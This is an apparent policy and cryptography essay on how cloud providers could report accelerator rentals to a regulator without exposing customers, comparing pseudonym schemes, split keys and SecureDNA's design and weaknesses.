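Bands also protect a joined record less than they protect a single report. Ten bands of 1,000 reveal at most 3.3 bits per report, which leaves at least 20 candidates out of 200 if customers are spread evenly. Three linked reports can reveal up to 10 bits, more than enough to single out one of the 200. Bands wide enough to hide X after linking are mostly too wide to show that X has passed the threshold.

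As a compromise, each provider could send a band that officials can read, together with the exact amount in encrypted form. An independent key holder would decrypt the exact amounts only for codes whose bands could add up to more than 10,000. The regulator wouldn't have to ask the providers for exact amounts, so A wouldn't learn from a request that X also rents elsewhere.

### Delay

A rival gains little from learning about a training run after the model has come out. Sending the regulator the reports three months late would therefore make the information less valuable, but it wouldn't make X harder to recognise. X might even be easier to recognise by then, because more announcements will have appeared, and the EDPB notes that re-identification generally becomes more likely over time.

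How much a delay matters depends on what the duty is for. X's 60-day project runs from 1 December to 29 January. If the December reports arrive at the beginning of April, the regulator finds out two months after the project has ended. That may be good enough if X only had to file some paperwork. It is too late if the regulator was supposed to inspect X's safety measures before training, or stop an unlicensed rental to a Chinese company.

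### Only the customers above the threshold

If independent servers compare the hidden totals and report only the codes with totals above 10,000, the regulator receives nothing about Y or Z. But if five companies stop at 9,900, possibly to avoid the threshold, the regulator can't see that unless the servers also publish a count of near misses.

This output still reveals a little about X each month. If its code first appears in September and Tarvik announced a cluster in the Gulf that month, an official can guess that X is Tarvik. The pool of candidates is also smaller than 200. If only 20 companies could plausibly afford more than 10,000 accelerators, 4.3 bits of information are enough to identify one. Threshold-only output therefore mainly protects customers who stay below the threshold.

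### Limits on queries

The last option is to keep the detailed record but restrict how officials search it. Each query would need a stated purpose, such as a case number, and the system would log who asked what. It could also limit the number of queries and require a second official to approve any query about a single code.

A system that answers only questions about ten or more customers can still reveal how much one customer rents. Suppose an official asks for the total number of accelerators rented in northern Europe and gets 61,500, then asks for the same total without customers that also rent in the Gulf and gets 57,000. Both groups are large enough, but if X is the only customer in both regions, the difference is X's 4,500 accelerators there. To prevent this, the system would have to compare each query with earlier ones, including those from the official's colleagues, or add noise to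 the totals.

Requiring officials to state a purpose mainly prevents browsing, which is sometimes how they discover things. Someone looking through the codes might notice two that seem to belong to the same group. A regulator could still allow some of these discoveries by approving a few standard searches in advance. Each month, the system would list every code above 10,000 and every pair of codes that might belong together, without anyone opening the other records.

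A log only deters people who expect somebody to read it. Similarly, the EDPB generally assumes that people will obey a legal ban on identifying someone, unless there is evidence that nobody monitors or enforces it. It gives much less weight to a ban that exists only in a contract. A rule against unmasking customers should therefore be in the statute, and someone outside the regulator should check the log.

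## Who must be trusted, and with what

A log of queries helps only if the people it covers act alone. An official may have a friend at a provider, and an issuer may hand over its key under pressure. The table shows what each party can learn under each design, by itself and with one partner. "Issuer" here includes a converter or the servers that add up hidden totals.

A provider can always tell the regulator its own customers' names, so the fifth column lists the pairs that can name other providers' customers.

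| Design | Issuer alone learns | A provider alone learns | The regulator alone learns | Pairs that can name other providers' customers | If a key leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | No issuer | Its own customers' codes | Every customer's identifier | No partner needed | No key |
| Keyed pseudonym | Which companies rent from which providers | Its own customers' codes | Linked amounts | Issuer and regulator; provider and regulator | Anyone with the reports can name every customer |
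| Converter | The same, unless it creates pseudonyms blindly | Codes that match nobody else's | Linked amounts | Issuer and regulator; provider and regulator | Anyone with the reports can name every customer |
| Blind signature | Which companies have registered | Its own customers' codes | Linked amounts | None | A thief can make extra codes but learns no names |
| Oblivious keyed function | Number and timing of requests | Its own customers' codes | Linked amounts | Issuer and regulator; provider and regulator | Anyone with the reports can name every customer |
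| Private set intersection | No issuer | Length of the other lists | Linked amounts for one run | Provider and regulator | Nothing, unless every provider's exponent leaks |
| Threshold-only totals | Each server sees how many reports share a code | Its own customers' amounts | Codes above the threshold | Provider and regulator, for customers above the threshold | Nothing, unless every provider's exponent leaks |

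The oblivious keyed function has the same last two entries as the ordinary keyed pseudonym, although its issuer never sees an identifier. The blinding hides A's requests but does not protect the codes in the regulator's files. An issuer with the key 7 can hash X's registration number to 4, compute 4^7 = 8, and ask the regulator what it has under 8.

Blind-signed codes do better because customers pick them at random. Someone who steals the signing key can produce unlimited valid codes and split their own rentals among them, which defeats the linking without exposing any customers. Certified secrets behave similarly because only a customer can compute their own tag.

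In every row, one provider can expose a customer's whole record by revealing who the customer is. If A tells the regulator that its customer with 4,500 accelerators is X, the regulator also learns what X rents from B and C.

### Testing guesses

Keyed pseudonyms, converters and oblivious keyed functions all let somebody turn an identifier into a pseudonym on request, so anyone allowed to make requests can test a guess about who is behind a pseudonym. Suppose the regulator has 200 pseudonyms and a list of the 200 companies they probably belong to. A colluding provider submits the companies' registration numbers and passes the resulting pseudonyms to the regulator, which compares them with its files to identify each company. Encrypting the results so that only the regulator can read them does not prevent this, because the regulator is part of the collusion. A provider can run the same test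 in private set intersection by adding the 200 companies to its own list.

Query limits prevent a provider from searching through all possible numbers, but not from testing a short list of guesses. Suppose a provider with 5,000 customers may make 5,250 requests a quarter, which leaves 250 for corrections. At 250 guesses a quarter, trying every US employer number would take a million years, but the provider could test a list of 200 in the first quarter.

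A limit on how often anyone may ask about a particular company would be more precise, but the issuer would have to know which company each request concerns. The designers of ODIS, a service that finds cryptocurrency addresses from phone numbers, faced this problem when they wanted to limit guesses at each user's password. According to the *Pith POPRF Specification*, they had to extend their oblivious function so that the service could see part of the input. In a compute scheme, the issuer could safely see the provider's name and the quarter, but if it could also see the customer, it would again know who rents from which provider.

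Request logs can help an auditor catch a provider that tests guesses, even when the issuer can't read the requests. A sent the blinded value 18 for X. To account for that request later, A can show an auditor X's contract and the blinding exponent 3, and the auditor can check that raising X's hash, 4, to that exponent gives 18. In the small group A could cheat, because Y's hash, 8, also gives 18 when squared. In a group of realistic size, A has no practical way to find an exponent that turns another company's hash into the same request. A provider that had tested 200 guesses would therefore have 200 requests that it couldn't match to contracts.

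The auditor shouldn't have the regulator's codes. Zimmer and colleagues recommend giving each part of a pseudonym system only the information it needs, and they count the frequency and timing of pseudonyms as information. In a compute scheme, the providers would submit requests, the regulator would read codes, and the auditor would see contracts and the request log. Any abuse would then require at least two parties, and the auditor would have a fair chance of discovering it afterwards.

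### Splitting the key

An issuer working with a regulator can test guesses on its own computer, so the two make no suspicious requests. Splitting the key among several holders makes such testing harder.

Suppose two holders split the key 7 into shares of 3 and 4, with all arithmetic modulo 23. For X's hash, 4, the first holder returns 4^3 = 18 and the second returns 4^4 = 3. A multiplies the two answers and gets 8, which is X's pseudonym, 4^7, because multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. Nobody has to combine the shares. Blinding still works. If A sends the blinded hash, 18, the holders return 13 and 4, whose product is 6, and A unblinds the 6 to get 8 as before.

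This arrangement stops working whenever either holder is offline. Shamir's secret sharing, which the over-threshold protocols use to find matches, works with any t of n holders. For t = 2, someone picks a random line whose height at position zero is the key, 7, such as 7 + 3i modulo 11. Holders 1, 2 and 3 each receive the line's height at their own position, which gives them 10, 2 and 5. Any two of these shares determine the line and therefore the key, but a single share reveals nothing about the key because every possible key has a line through that point.

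The holders don't need to reconstruct the key to use it. Each multiplies its share by a number that depends on who else is answering, and raises the request to the resulting power. For holder i, the multiplier is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other holders j who take part. With X's hash, 4, the three possible pairs work like this:

- Holders 1 and 2 have the multipliers 2 and 10, so their powers are 9 and 9. They return 13 and 13, whose product is 8.
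- Holders 1 and 3 have the multipliers 7 and 5, so their powers are 4 and 3. They return 3 and 18, whose product is 8.
- Holders 2 and 3 have the multipliers 3 and 9, so their powers are 6 and 1. They return 2 and 4, whose product is 8.

For a larger t, a curve with t − 1 random coefficients replaces the line, and t points determine it. If hackers had an independent 5% chance of breaking into each of five holders in a year, they would have about a 0.12% chance of getting the three shares they needed that year. The scheme would keep working with two holders offline.

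Holders can also refresh their shares without changing the key, by adding a line that is zero at position zero. Adding 4i to the shares above gives 3, 10 and 6, which still produce the key 7. A thief with holder 1's old share and holder 2's new one would calculate 2 × 10 − 10 = 10 instead of 7. To steal the key, the thief has to get enough shares between two refreshes.

### Who runs SecureDNA's key servers

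SecureDNA, a free service from a Swiss foundation, already uses a split key. Companies that make DNA to order use it to check whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen, without showing the order to anyone else. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. Software at the DNA maker cuts the order into short pieces, blinds each piece and sends it to the key servers. The software combines their responses into codes and sends these to a database, which compares them with the codes of known hazards.

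Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs (the letters of DNA) from makers in the United States, Europe and China. Their prototype could screen 10 billion base pairs a year at a running cost of about $8,000. A compute issuer with a few thousand requests a month would pay very little to split its key.

The design has five key servers, any three of which can answer. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes the network as one of independent authorities, but Baum and colleagues write that the key servers run on machines operated by SecureDNA. In that arrangement, the split protects against a hacker who breaks into one or two servers, but not against SecureDNA itself or a court that can give it orders.

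The prototype had only three key servers, and SecureDNA rented all of them from Amazon. A compute scheme couldn't rent all its key servers from Amazon, because Amazon would be one of the providers making reports.

Sherman and colleagues found other gaps between SecureDNA's design and its implementation. At the time of their review, SecureDNA generated the key in one place before splitting it, so a thief there could have stolen the whole key. The SecureDNA team said a later update would change this. It also had not yet implemented share refreshing, and planned instead to replace the whole key and rebuild the database.

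In SecureDNA, each DNA maker set the query limit in its own access token and could create as many tokens as it liked. A corrupt key server could also impersonate an honest DNA maker and use up that maker's allowance, and the log would have shown the wrong party as responsible. The fix took about five lines of code. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that it relies mainly on unpublished monitoring software to detect such abuse. The servers now enforce limits themselves. In a compute scheme, the issuer should set each provider's limit from the start and tie every request to that provider's cryptographic identity.

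The blinding held up well. Sherman and colleagues concluded that it protects the secrecy of orders even if the encryption on the connection fails.

### Getting honest reports

A scheme that leaks no private information can still miss X if C lies. C might leave X out, report 300 accelerators instead of 3,000, or enter another company's registration number. Zimmer and colleagues explicitly state that their design doesn't ensure records are authentic. Baum and colleagues likewise accept that software can't stop a DNA maker from skipping the check.

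SecureDNA lets honest companies prove that they took part, because its database returns a signed and dated confirmation of how many pieces it screened. An issuer could similarly sign a count of the pseudonyms C requested. An auditor could then compare that count with C's number of customers to detect missing requests, though not false ones.

Billing records are a good check on totals. If C rents 3,000 accelerators to X and 1,000 to Z but reports 300 and 1,000, its report is 2,700 short. At an assumed price of $2 an hour each, those accelerators would bring in about $3.9 million a month, which should be visible in C's accounts. The regulator can compare the accounts with the report without knowing any customer's name. Discounts make the comparison less precise, and it can't detect a wrong registration number, because that doesn't change the total.

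BBS proofs let a customer sign its own figure, which stops C from inflating the figure or attaching it to Y. But a customer that wants to stay below the threshold will readily sign an understated figure of 300 accelerators. Signed statements therefore protect customers from their providers much better than they protect the regulator from a customer and provider who collude.

An auditor who reads contracts and invoices can catch all three lies, but only for the customers they check. If C has 5,000 customers and the auditor picks 100 at random, X has a 2% chance of being among them. If the auditor takes the 100 largest invoices instead, X is almost certainly included. C could respond by splitting X's bill into ten small ones, so the auditor should also look at who paid.

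It is probably best to check totals against billing every month and have auditors check the identifiers of the largest customers once or twice a year. The auditors could recompute each code request from the customer's registration documents, using the provider's stored blinding exponents. They would see customers' names, but only at a provider that already has them.

### Secure hardware instead of a trusted issuer

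Some processors have a protected area whose memory even the computer's owner isn't supposed to be able to read. The chip can also sign a statement of which program is running there. An issuer could generate its key inside this area and publish the program, so providers could check that it deletes identifiers and enforces query limits. Even a simple HMAC issuer would then, in theory, learn nothing about who rents where.

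In October 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server and about $1,000 of equipment could extract secrets from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD processors, including keys that sign statements about which program is running. In January 2026, another team showed that whoever controlled the system software on an AMD server could take over a protected virtual machine from outside. AMD issued updates against that attack.

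In a linking scheme, a thief could steal the pseudonym key and name every customer in the stored reports. An attacker with a stolen signing key could also run an altered program that keeps all identifiers and still convince providers that it was the published one. This second attack is harder to notice.

Physical access is a particular concern because cloud providers own so many of the servers. If the issuer rented its protected machine from B, B's staff could get to it, and B has a commercial interest in knowing who rents from A. The issuer would have to keep the machine in its own building, and customers would again have to trust the people who can enter it.

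Secure hardware is still worth using as extra protection for each share of a split key, since an attacker would then have to break into several machines in different places. It also has to fit how people work. SecureDNA encrypts stored keys with a passphrase, but Sherman and colleagues found that it writes the passphrase in plain text to a location the user chooses, which may be an ordinary file.

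### If the mathematics fails

Most of the designs here depend on how hard it is to find a secret exponent in a large group, which is called the discrete logarithm problem. RSA instead depends on the difficulty of splitting the public number N into its prime factors, as 33 splits into 3 and 11. If somebody found a fast way to solve these problems, the designs would fail in different ways:

- Keyed pseudonyms based on HMAC use neither problem, so the codes would remain safe. An eavesdropper who had recorded the connections between providers and issuer might be able to decrypt them, however, and read the identifiers.
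- An oblivious keyed function would lose its key. An issuer that had published 2^7 = 13 so that providers could check its answers would have given away the 7.
- A converter's encrypted requests would become readable. Somebody who knew one customer's codes at A and at the regulator could also find the power that connects them and join the two sets of records. Names might still be safe if the converter first applied an HMAC to each identifier.
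- In private set intersection, a regulator that recognised one customer could calculate the combined exponent for that run, then use a dictionary attack to name the rest.
- Certified secrets would let an attacker connect a customer's tags from different quarters, unless the customer used enough secrets.
- RSA blind signatures would become easy to forge, so a customer could give itself a second code. The old codes would reveal no names, because they are random.

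Some blinded messages would stay hidden even from an attacker with unlimited computing power. For example, the 18 that A sent to the issuer is equally likely to have been X's 4 with the exponent 3, Y's 8 with the exponent 2, or Z's 13 with the exponent 4. The same protection applies to a message blinded for an RSA signature, and to the random shares in the threshold-only scheme as long as an attacker doesn't get both.

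Lists for private set intersection don't have this protection, because a provider uses one exponent for all its customers. A sent B the numbers 18 and 6 for X and Y. Raising 18 to the 7th power gives 6, just as raising X's 4 to the 7th power gives Y's 8. Someone who could calculate discrete logarithms would therefore see that the list fits X and Y and no other pair of the three customers. In the oblivious function, A picks a new exponent for each customer, so this pattern doesn't appear.

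Losing the regulator's stored reports would do the most damage. If the reports used an oblivious function, an attacker could calculate each quarter's key from the issuer's public key and test a billion employer numbers. At 20,000 guesses a second, the testing would take about 14 hours for each quarter, and changing keys every quarter would only make the attacker repeat it. The attacker would then have a list of which American companies had rented accelerators, when, from whom and how many.

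This risk became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether any of the designs here are at risk. They see no immediate threat to the public, but they now plan to replace their own cryptography in the first half of 2027 rather than several years from now.

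They are moving to post-quantum standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which the weaknesses don't affect. Three days earlier, eight companies had backed the US government's call for everyone to switch faster, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The eight include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all rent out computing power. But the standards cover encryption and ordinary signatures, not blind signatures or oblivious keyed functions, so the switch would protect the connections between providers and issuer but not the codes.

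Researchers have proposed replacements for the oblivious function. Propson (2023), in *Efficient Distributed Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions from LWE*, describes a split-key version for DNA screening based on learning with errors, a different mathematical problem. SecureDNA's team told Sherman and colleagues that it doubted any post-quantum version would be fast and compact enough. A compute issuer could wait much longer for each answer, so that objection matters less here.

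A newer scheme isn't necessarily stronger. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers.

In the meantime, a separate office could run every incoming code through HMAC, pass only the results to the regulator, and destroy the key and switch to a new one at the end of each quarter. An attacker who later broke the oblivious function could not test guesses against the regulator's stored codes, but the regulator also could not look up a company in old reports.

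### Choosing the issuer

The regulator shouldn't also be the issuer. The same objection applies to the SEC's plan to control the audit trail. A different public agency would have no commercial interest in customers' plans, and a statute could forbid it from sharing its key. But it would answer to the same government as the regulator, and a later government could change the statute. Foreign customers would see little difference between one US agency and another.

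An industry body would have reason to protect customers' secrets, since the providers funding it would lose business after a leak. It would have less reason to pursue a provider that protected a large customer by entering a false number. Its staff might also take jobs with the providers, and a court in its home country could order it to hand over the key.

Brandão and colleagues warned in their comments on the US login broker that a subpoena could force parties to collude. They recommended deciding at the design stage which investigations a system should allow, so that an inquiry into one user doesn't expose the others. A split key suits this well because, under a court order about one company, each holder could apply its share to that company's number and return the result without releasing the share.

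An issuer can also destroy old keys that it doesn't want to hand over. Baum and colleagues suggest a compromise for DNA orders, in which trusted parties each keep part of the old keys and release them only after a catastrophe.

Several countries could act as issuer jointly, each holding one share. If each request needed answers from any three of five holders, a US court could compel the American holder but would still need two foreign ones. Allied governments might agree to help each other, so the holders should include countries that don't usually act together. However, any three could stop the scheme by withdrawing, perhaps over an unrelated trade dispute. A joint arrangement would also take years to negotiate, while an agency or an industry body could start within months.

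SecureDNA tried to look neutral to the United States and China by basing itself in Switzerland and refusing government money. That may have helped it attract partners in both countries, but one foundation still runs all the key servers.

For a scheme that begins in the United States, the most practical choice seems to be five holders: a public agency outside the Commerce Department, an industry body, a university or non-profit organisation, and two foreign agencies. Any three could together produce a pseudonym. Three of the holders would be American, so a US court could in principle compel them to produce one. Requiring four holders would prevent this, but the scheme would then stop if two were offline. Each holder should also keep its share on its own machines. If all five rented servers from the same American cloud provider, that company could reach every share, and one court order might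 too.
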